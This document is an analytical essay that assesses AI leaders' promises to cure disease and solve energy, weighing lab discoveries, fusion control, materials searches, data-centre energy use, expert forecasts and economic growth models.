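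Anthropic had good reasons to look there. The enzymes that made genetic engineering possible came from bacteria, which use them to cut up the DNA of invading viruses. Another enzyme, from a microbe in a Yellowstone hot spring, became the basis of PCR, the standard way of copying DNA for medical tests. More such tools probably exist in nature, and a thousand agents can look through far more DNA than a laboratory's staff could.

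In early October, however, nobody yet knew what the new system does. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, calls the work a major advance because the AI did it mostly on its own, but says the system may have no use. Biologists took 20 years to get from noticing CRISPR's odd repeats to confirming their function in an experiment. They should need much less time now because they have better databases and know what to look for, but somebody still has to make the enzymes and see what they do.

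The finding may not have been new either. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

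If Mestre is right about the guidance, the discovery is weaker evidence that AI can do biology on its own. If Anthropic is right, the agents independently found in a day what specialists had found by slower means, which is impressive. Either way, the discovery probably did little to speed up science. The agents sped up science only to the extent that the discovery would have come later without them, and by Mestre's account a human team had already made it.

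### When AI runs the experiments

A few laboratories let software choose the experiments while robots carry them out. The best known is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. Its software picks a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and a program analyzes the product's X-ray pattern to identify what formed. If the recipe fails, the software tries another. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

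In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were known compounds whose atoms are less ordered than the software assumed. The robots had made real powders, but the automatic check of what those powders were was poor, so working faster only produced mistaken successes faster. Chemists have no tool for catching such errors that is as reliable as a proof checker is in mathematics.

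AI did better on an experiment that was easier to score. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5, OpenAI's main model the previous summer, to a robotic laboratory. Over six rounds the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and it cut the cost by 40% compared with the best earlier recipe. The protein glows, so a machine can measure the yield by its brightness, and each reaction takes only hours. Those conditions are close to ideal for an AI, and the researchers tested only one protein.

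Neither project gave human scientists the same robots and the same problem, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the AI and how much from running so many experiments.

Some of an experimenter's skill may also be hard to learn from text. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, the mathematician Auffinger (2026), who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists, writes that the intuition for setting up an experiment "feels like witchcraft" to him. A published proof contains nearly everything a reader needs to check it, but a published experiment often leaves out the small adjustments that made it work, so a model can't learn them from the paper.

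### Is science as a whole speeding up?

For about six months, one paper seemed to show that AI was greatly speeding up laboratory research. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (November 2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool for designing materials to its research teams in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and journalists and other researchers cited it widely.

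In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details, citing student privacy. The 44% figure still turns up in arguments about AI and science, and it should carry no weight in them, though the episode isn't evidence that AI fails to help in laboratories. A real study with that design would be very valuable, because comparing teams that get a tool early with teams that get it late separates the tool's effect from the talent of the people who choose to use it.

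The best large study of scientists' use of AI, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026), analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may have taken up AI sooner, so we can't attribute the whole difference to AI. Much of the AI in these papers was also older machine learning rather than the agents of 2026.

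Hao and colleagues also found that AI use was associated with a range of topics about 5% narrower and with scientists engaging 22% less with one another's work. They think AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data. If so, individual scientists can gain while science as a whole explores less, and research on the diseases with the fewest records would be the last to benefit.

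An increase in papers per scientist is also now weak evidence of more discoveries. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found that researchers who began using language models to write then posted between 24% and 89% more manuscripts, depending on their field and background. Polished prose used to be a rough sign of good work, but among these manuscripts it no longer was. Outside mathematics, there is little sign yet of a general acceleration.

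## Could AI solve energy?

After disease, energy is the problem AI leaders most often promise to solve. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace (quoted in Fortune, 2024). In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that "fusion's gonna work" within a few years. He was talking about Helion, a company he had invested in and chaired at the time (Fortune, 2025). That June he wrote that intelligence and energy would both become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, according to Tech Economy.

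In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis said that energy should cost "basically zero" if AI helped to solve fusion, batteries and superconductors. He also said that only more technology would solve climate change, because he didn't expect people to act together quickly enough. In February 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that he expected a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, with new materials solving the energy crisis through fusion or better solar power. Amodei mentioned energy in his 2024 essay but concentrated on other areas.

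### Controlling a plasma

Fusion joins light atoms into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the sun. DeepMind works on tokamaks, ring-shaped chambers in which magnets hold the fuel away from the walls. The fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons, and its temperature is more than 100 million degrees Celsius. The plasma is unstable, so a control system has to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second.

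In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, used a neural network to control the shape of the plasma in a tokamak called TCV. They trained the network in a simulator, scoring it on how closely the plasma matched a requested shape, and then had it control the real machine's 19 magnetic coils. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* describes the shapes it produced, including two separate plasmas in the chamber at once, which nobody had managed in TCV before. Engineers usually design a new controller for each shape, but here they only had to change the goal. TCV holds a plasma for a few seconds at most and generates no power, so the result was an advance in running a research machine.

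DeepMind now works with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company building a tokamak called SPARC. According to *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (Google DeepMind, 2025), DeepMind's TORAX simulator lets CFS run millions of virtual experiments before turning SPARC on. AI agents can search those simulations for the combination of magnet currents, fuel and heating that produces the most energy within the machine's limits. DeepMind is also studying how a controller could sweep the exhaust heat along the wall to avoid damaging any one spot.

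Running a tokamak suits AI for much the same reasons as protein folding did, except that a simulator can supply the training data. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses this option. The simulator has to be accurate, though. CFS can check the simulator TORAX against older tokamaks, but can't fully test it until SPARC is running. In October 2025, CFS planned to have SPARC fully on in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025).

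According to Commercial Fusion, an industry publication, DeepMind is helping to model and operate SPARC rather than changing its core design. CFS wants SPARC to be the first magnetic machine to get more power from fusion than it takes to sustain the plasma, which is still well short of a power station. An American laser laboratory passed a similar milestone in 2022, when it got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after delivering 2.05 megajoules to it, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. A commercial plant would have to power all its own equipment, turn heat into electricity and survive years of bombardment by neutrons. The World Economic Forum's *How AI will help get fusion from lab to grid* (2025) gives an optimistic date of some time in the 2030s for fusion's first contribution to national grids.

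### Searching for new materials

A better battery, solar cell or superconducting magnet may depend on a crystal that nobody has made yet. In November 2023 DeepMind published the results of GNoME, a system for predicting which crystals are stable, meaning that they won't break down into other compounds. The software proposed candidates, often by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated the energy of each one, and a slower physics calculation checked the most promising. The researchers then trained the network on those results to improve its predictions. The process produced 2.2 million new structures, and the researchers put forward about 380,000 of them as the most stable.

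Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, so the predictions were often credible. But a stable crystal may be useless or too expensive to make. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements, which are impractical for batteries. The A-Lab, whose disputed materials were discussed earlier, used GNoME's data in choosing its targets.

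Searching for materials for a particular use has produced something more practical. In January 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, announced that they had used AI and physics calculations to narrow 32 million candidate materials for batteries to 18. They made one, tested it in a prototype and said it could cut the lithium needed by up to 70%. Google DeepMind has since announced plans for an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026 to make and test materials, including superconductors.

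None of these projects has had long to reach the market. Researchers made the first perovskite solar cell in 2009. Perovskites are a family of crystals that can improve on silicon panels, but the first commercial shipment of panels using them to a large solar farm came in 2024. Researchers spent much of those fifteen years trying to stop the crystals from degrading in heat and damp. AI might have suggested better recipes, but a company still has to show that a panel will survive decades outdoors. Like surrogate endpoints in medicine, accelerated ageing tests shorten the wait but can mislead.

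### Running the grid

AI is already useful for running electricity grids. Operators have to match supply with demand from moment to moment, which is harder with wind and solar power because their output varies with the weather. In 2019 DeepMind reported that forecasting the output of American wind farms 36 hours ahead had made their electricity about 20% more valuable, since the farms could promise deliveries in advance.

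AI can also help existing power lines carry more electricity. Operators often set a fixed limit for each line based on cautious weather assumptions, but a line can safely carry more when the wind cools it. In a summary of its 2025 report, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, estimates that wide use of existing AI tools could free up 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity and save the power sector up to $110 billion a year.

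In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis suggested that AI could get "30-40% more efficiency" out of national grids. Networks lose only about 8% of the electricity they carry worldwide, so he can't have meant reducing those losses. The figure is more plausible if he meant using the equipment more fully, because companies build grids for the busiest hours of the year and leave much of the capacity idle at other times.

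The obstacles to doing this are mostly ordinary. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest barrier to using AI. Policies that open up electricity data cover only 10% of the world's consumption, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, so a better model would often lack the data it needs.

### What a better design can't remove

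Even a perfect fusion reactor would not make energy free. Suppose a plant costs $5,000 per kilowatt of capacity, runs 90% of the time, and has no fuel or staff to pay for. If its owners borrow at 7% and repay the loan over 30 years, the electricity costs about 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, before the cost of delivering it. To bring that down to 1 cent, they would have to build the plant for less than $1,000 per kilowatt. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", but nuclear fission did not provide it, because reactors were expensive even though uranium fuel was cheap.

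The Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia gives some idea of how much depends on construction. Its two newest reactors were finished in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost roughly $35 billion instead of the $14 billion originally estimated. Chinese companies built reactors of the same American design for far less because of differences in wages, supply chains, regulation and the builders' experience. The companies at Vogtle also began building before they had finished the detailed engineering, and then had to redo work, so an AI that planned the project well could have saved years without inventing anything.

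Inventors have even less cost left to cut in solar power. Panels make up roughly a quarter to a third of the cost of a large American solar farm, so free panels would cut the total by no more than a third. More efficient panels could save more, because the same output would need less land, steel and labour. Neither would shorten the wait to connect to the grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had requested a connection nearly five years earlier. A grid operator has to study whether each project would overload its lines, and AI could speed up that calculation. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, began working with Google on tools for this in 2025. But the operator may still find that the project needs a new transmission line, which takes years to approve and build.

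Even the AI companies, which have the strongest models, an urgent need for electricity and plenty of money, are waiting for grid connections, transformers and gas turbines like everyone else. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected their spending to rise by another 75% in 2026. Some American developers are trying to avoid the queue by building gas plants on site, but the IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of those projects have started clearing land or building. Today's models are not AGI, and a far more capable system with good robots might build factories and power lines much faster, but it would still need permission from the people who live nearby.

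That weakens Hassabis's argument that technology can replace collective action on climate change. Solar and wind power are already cheap in much of the world, but people still have to agree on where to put power lines and who pays for them, and they would have to do the same for fusion plants.

### Does AI save more energy than it uses?

Hassabis said in March 2025 that the energy AI models use would be "very small" compared with the savings they make (UK Tech News, 2025). In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The projection is based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The increase of about 515 TWh is equivalent to about 59 gigawatts of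 continuous power use over a year.

In its earlier 2026 report, the IEA estimated that proven uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules (roughly 3,600 TWh) of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption, if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. The table shows how much of that saving the world would need to achieve to break even, depending on what we count as AI's energy use.

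| What we count as AI's cost | Energy per year | Share of the possible saving needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in data-centre electricity, 2025 to 2030 | 515 TWh | 14% |
| All data-centre electricity in 2030 | 1,000 TWh | 28% |
| The fuel behind that electricity, if it all came from plants with 45% efficiency | 2,200 TWh | 62% |
| Extra energy use if AI makes the economy grow faster (IEA range) | 1,200 to 4,800 TWh | 33% to 133% |

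The first two rows overstate AI's benefit, because most of the saving is in fuels and heat, while data centres use electricity, which often takes about twice as much fuel to produce. The third row understates the benefit, since some of the electricity will come from wind, solar and nuclear power. All three compare demand in 2030 with savings in 2035, when data centres will probably use more. They also count every data centre, including those that run email and video. For electricity alone, the best single figure is for heating and cooling buildings, where AI could save 300 TWh a year, according to Energy Digital's *IEA*. That would cover 58% of the growth in data-centre demand.

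The last row matters most because it shows the IEA's estimate that faster economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. I converted those percentages using the same base as the 3% saving. At the upper end, the extra demand would cancel the entire saving. The extra energy wouldn't be wasted, since people would be richer, but emissions would not fall unless that energy were clean.

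The IEA's *AI and climate change*, part of its 2025 report, estimates that wide use of existing AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, four times what data centres would emit in its central case. Subtracting the data centre emissions leaves a net reduction of about 1,050 million tonnes, or 3% of the world's emissions from burning fuel in 2024. The agency says there is "currently no momentum" to ensure that companies adopt these tools, and that driverless cars could undo some of the benefit by drawing people away from public transport.

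These estimates exclude breakthroughs such as a new battery or working fusion, so they can't refute Altman or Hassabis. They do show that "fixing the climate" depends almost entirely on inventions that don't exist yet. It is also hard to justify AI's current electricity demand by today's savings, because the world could have most of those savings without most of the expected growth in demand. Narrow AI tools can detect methane leaks or adjust a building's heating, while the electricity use of data centres built for AI is on course to triple by 2030, largely to train and run general models.

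### Can early demand pay for later abundance?

AI companies' better defence is that their demand will finance the clean energy that everyone uses later. Solar panels became cheap this way. Their price fell by roughly 20% each time the world's total production doubled, and German subsidies paid for some of the early, expensive doublings.

Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Conditional agreements to buy power from small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts by the time of the IEA's 2026 report. Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from CFS's first commercial fusion plant. If the plant ran constantly, this would provide about 1.75 TWh a year. Covering the projected growth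 in data-centre demand by 2030 would take nearly 300 such purchases.

Whether these orders make power cheaper depends on how much builders learn from each reactor. At 300 megawatts each, 45 gigawatts would take 150 reactors, or about seven doublings of the number built. The last reactor would cost a fifth as much as the first if costs fell as fast with each doubling as they have for solar, but about 70% as much if they fell by 5%. Large reactors in the United States and France became more expensive as companies built more of them, though supporters of small reactors argue that factory production will change this. The orders are also conditional, so builders will learn from them only if the plants go ahead.

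Temple (2024), in *MIT Technology Review*, objected to the suggestion that AI's electricity use today doesn't much matter because clean power will be abundant later. Carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries, so a clean plant built in 2040 doesn't undo the emissions of 2027. For now, fossil fuels meet much of the new demand. Kitson reports that the IEA expects that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres, and coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. Gas plants can run for 30 years or more. The argument that clean power will come later would look much stronger if the conditional contracts led to construction, if the tenth small reactor cost clearly less than the first, and if companies closed the new gas plants early once cleaner power arrived.

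## What do scientists, economists and forecasters expect instead?

Many people who develop drugs or study disease are enthusiastic about AI but reject the AI companies' timetable. In November 2026 David Ricks, chief executive of the American drug company Eli Lilly, responded to Amodei's forecast that several major diseases would be relics in less than a decade. In a post reprinted in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026), Ricks wrote that this would be amazing but was "not likely", because the map of biology is "still largely a blank page" and proof from randomised human trials takes so long. He is excited about AI in his industry and expects progress to be "steady and incremental".

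Ricks thinks the most useful AI for drug developers will be narrow. In March he said that general chatbots were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because companies train them on human language (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). He wants many separate models like AlphaFold that each predict one kind of thing, and he estimated that protein structure is perhaps one of a thousand kinds of problem his industry faces. By that rough count, even the twenty AlphaFolds that Hassabis thinks should exist by now would cover only 2% of the problems. Ricks may be underrating general models, which have improved quickly at diagnosis. But even a much better one would need some way to learn the biology that people don't yet understand, and in October he guessed that people understand only about 10% of biology (DeepTech深科技, 2026, *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长，人类可能只掌握10%的生物学知识*).

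Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in medicine, considers himself a Hassabis "superfan", according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. He still calls the 5-to-10-year timetable hype. *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) quotes him saying "there's no precedent" for new drugs changing everything so quickly. That argument won't persuade anyone who thinks AI itself is unprecedented. Topol does expect AI to improve health a great deal. His 2025 book *Super Agers* describes AI that combines a person's genes, scans and medical records to predict heart disease, cancer or Alzheimer's years ahead, so that doctors can prevent or delay it. Prevention could save many lives even if AI produces no new cures.

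Huffington objects that an estimated 80% of chronic disease and early death comes from how people live, which AI can't cure. Lilly's obesity drugs are a partial counterexample, because they reduce appetite and so change how people eat.

Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, expects AI to make discovery more efficient, including research into how drugs act in the body. In Bloomberg's *Why AI Hasn't Cured Anything...Yet, According to Jennifer Doudna* (2026), she said that researchers won't be able to "simulate our way to an understanding of the human body", that some kinds of testing will still be necessary, and that the models need better data. She hopes doctors will be able to move quickly and cheaply from diagnosing a rare disease to treating it with CRISPR. In 2025 doctors gave a baby known as KJ the first fully personalised CRISPR therapy, which cost about $800,000.

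When an interviewer asked Doudna a month later whether she had changed her mind, she said that AI speeds up scientists' work but doesn't produce "the new ideas that come out of left field", according to Bloomberg's *Jennifer Doudna* (2026). Both interviews came before the autumn's mathematics results, which weaken any general claim that AI can't find what experts have missed but don't affect her points about testing and data.

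Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who has written about drug discovery for more than twenty years, is also sceptical about the data. Transformer reports that he wrote that researchers have "piles and piles" of it but don't know how to clean it up, or whether they even can. But Lowe told *The New York Times* in 2019 that chemists who use machines would replace those who don't. In 2021 he argued on his blog that AI would help most by improving how researchers choose drug targets and predict toxicity, not by finding molecules faster.

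Some biotechnology founders are more hopeful. Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI won't cure cancer but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease. The investor Jory Bell said he favours companies that have found a new way to collect data where none exists.

### Do experts underrate fast-moving technologies?

Optimists reply that experts have often been too cautious. The IEA's main scenarios underestimated the growth of solar power for years. In the spring of 2020, many vaccine specialists thought a COVID-19 vaccine would take longer than 12 to 18 months, but regulators authorised the first ones before the end of the year.

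Experts on AI have recently made the same mistake about mathematics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), part of a three-year series of surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), covers 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. They answered in August and September 2025. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each have a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

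An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so a single surprise proves little. But the panel also expected too little progress on another measure. In the spring of 2026, experts predicted the longest software tasks that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

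Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about laboratory work, overestimating how much AI would help. In a randomised trial, novices attempted three core biology tasks with either a language model from mid-2025 or only the internet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecaster expected 27% of the people with AI and 12% of the others to succeed, but only 5% of those with AI and 7% of the others did.

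People have been too hopeful about medicine for much longer. In 2003, the director of the US National Cancer Institute set a goal of ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015. Almost 600,000 Americans died of cancer that year. *Only a Constellation of Stars* (Reid, 2026) covers 55 years of promises from respected institutions to cure everything. None came true, though most led to real, less dramatic progress.

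Genome sequencing is an example of both errors. When President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome in 2000, he said it would revolutionise the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". The cost of sequencing a genome then fell from about $100 million to under $1,000, but most diseases still have no genetic treatment. This record suggests that AI may well arrive sooner than experts think, but it gives much less reason to expect the same of cures. The main exception, the COVID-19 vaccines, had the unusual advantages described earlier.

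### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer an explanation for this pattern in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). By "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. They separate three kinds of progress that move at different speeds:

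- Methods, such as a more capable language model, can improve within months.
- Products take longer, because developers have to make a general ability reliable enough for a particular job, and they often discover the problems only when people use it.
- Adoption is slowest, because people and organisations have to change their habits, training, rules and sometimes their buildings.

Factory owners took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electricity. At first they replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory around the flow of work and retrained their staff.

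Narayanan and Kapoor's medical examples include a program from the health records company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but researchers who checked it in a hospital found that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors usually do once they suspect an infection. A better model would help with errors like this, but somebody still had to test the program on patients to discover the problem.

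Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ChatGPT's spread to hundreds of millions of people within about two years is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because counting users exaggerates adoption. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it helped with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

The mathematics results of 2026 partly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, because a mathematician can use a proof without waiting for a product, a regulator or a reorganised workplace. But the results also count against them. They expected few intellectual tasks in which AI could far outperform human experts, as it does in chess, and mathematics now looks like such a task. The results don't undermine their case for slow progress in medicine, which depends on the second and third speeds. That case would be in doubt if one company could run everything from discovery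 to trials, with few outsiders needing to change how they work.

### Small gains or explosive growth?

Economists disagree even more widely. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects little from AI within ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) he estimated its effect on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital:

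productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI changes × average cost saving on those tasks

He took the inputs from earlier studies. About 19.9% of all tasks were exposed to AI, and companies could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saved about 27% of labour costs on such tasks. Labour made up a little over half of the tasks' total cost, so the overall saving was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

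The result depends entirely on those inputs, which describe the AI of about 2023. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with early language models in writing and customer support. With AI affecting half of all tasks, 80% of those profitable to automate, and an overall saving of 40%, the same formula would give 16% over a decade, about 24 times as much. The formula is only an approximation for changes that large.

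Acemoglu also left out faster science because he thought it unlikely to have a large economic effect within ten years. His estimate is therefore not evidence about whether AI will cure diseases. GDP is also a poor measure of the value of cures. If a cheap pill prevented Alzheimer's, families would benefit enormously, but spending on nursing homes, which counts towards GDP, would fall.

Some growth models predict the opposite extreme. Normally, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because nobody is available to run them. If AI and robots could do all the work, companies could build workers as well as machines, and the gains would stop shrinking. In the simplest version, output is *Y* = *AK*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is how much each unit of it produces in a year. The growth rate is then

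*g* = *sA* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest and *δ* is the share of machines that wears out each year. With *s* at 25%, *δ* at 5% and *A* at one third, the economy grows by 3.3% a year. If better AI raised *A* to 1, it would grow by 20%. If AI also did the research that raises *A*, growth would keep accelerating.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises this literature. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models in which AI automates both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour, but they acknowledge that regulation, physical limits or a failure to control AI could prevent such growth.

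Acemoglu assumes that AI will profitably take over about 5% of tasks in ten years, while models that predict explosive growth assume it can do nearly all of them. Even a few essential tasks that stay slow, such as clinical trials, could hold growth down, as in Kording and Marinescu's model.

Karger and colleagues tested whether economists disagree mainly about how quickly AI will progress or about how it will affect the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Everyone predicted American economic growth, first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, and then assuming slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks,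 and automated researchers finish years of work in months or even days.

| Group | Average chance of the rapid scenario | Growth in the late 2040s, all things considered | Growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | Not above the other scenarios | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
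| Public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

At 3.5% a year an economy doubles in about 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. That is a large difference, but it falls far short of a century of progress in a decade. Experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. An economist can therefore accept much of what Amodei says about AI and still reject his conclusion.

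Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (about 3%) finished the survey, though the researchers adjusted the economists' answers for differences in experience and location. The survey also closed before the mathematics results. No economy has ever had AI like that in the rapid scenario, so the economists may have kept their forecasts too close to familiar growth rates.

### What forecasting panels expect from medicine

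LEAP's questions are closer to the promise. In the 2025 wave, the median expert predicted that AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them would account for 1.6% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters predicted 45% for 2040 and the public 15%. Experts disagreed widely about 2040, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 10% to 50%.

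A high share wouldn't necessarily mean more cures, since nearly all new drugs could count as AI-discovered even if trials took as long and failed as often as before. The forecast for 2027 might depend on a single drug, zasocitinib, and on whether the judges count it as AI-discovered, a label its inventors avoid.

Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports predictions that a panel made in June and July 2026. The experts' median forecast for 2050 was 1.65 million deaths from the three diseases if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Doctors can already treat all three diseases, and many panel members blamed the remaining deaths on poverty and weak health systems more than on missing drugs. Several thought AI might help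 mainly by making poor countries richer.

Experts expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Life expectancy rose by 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. Even with rapid AI progress, experts expect it to rise by 16 years over the next 77, only about a quarter faster. Amodei expects a lifespan of about 150 within a decade of powerful AI.

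The panel also expects AGI later than the companies do. In spring 2026 its organisers defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date given was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Even if Amodei is right about what follows AGI, adding his 5 to 10 years to the median date would put the results of his compressed century between 2055 and 2060.

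Questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers had to correct their description of a 23% figure for rapid progress, because the experts had been predicting the panel's later judgement rather than the chance of rapid progress.

Older surveys of AI researchers show how quickly such dates can move. In a 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023, the date was 2047. The wording of the question made a bigger difference than the year of the survey. When the same team asked a similar-sounding question, when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116.

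LEAP's experts have also become modestly more impressed by AI. Panel members rated its likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, while the public's average barely changed.

The public is also less hopeful than the experts. In the same spring survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 found a wider gap for medicine, with 84% of AI experts and 44% of American adults expecting AI to benefit medical care. Experts know more about AI, but many also earn their living from it, which may make them more optimistic.

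### Who expects what, and by when

| Who | What they expect | By when | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Cures for most diseases | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | AI can speed up or get around the slow steps |
| Ricks | Steady, incremental progress | No date | Human trials set the pace, and most of biology is unknown |
| Topol | Better health, but not cures for all major diseases | Next 10 years | Medicine has never changed that fast |
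| Doudna | Faster discovery, with scientists supplying the new ideas | No date | Simulation can't replace testing |
| Lowe | Chemists who use AI replace those who don't | No date | The available data is too messy for AI to solve the hardest problems |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Change as large as electricity brought | Over decades | Products and adoption lag behind methods |
| Acemoglu | 0.66% higher productivity | Ten years from 2024 | AI profitably changes about 5% of tasks |
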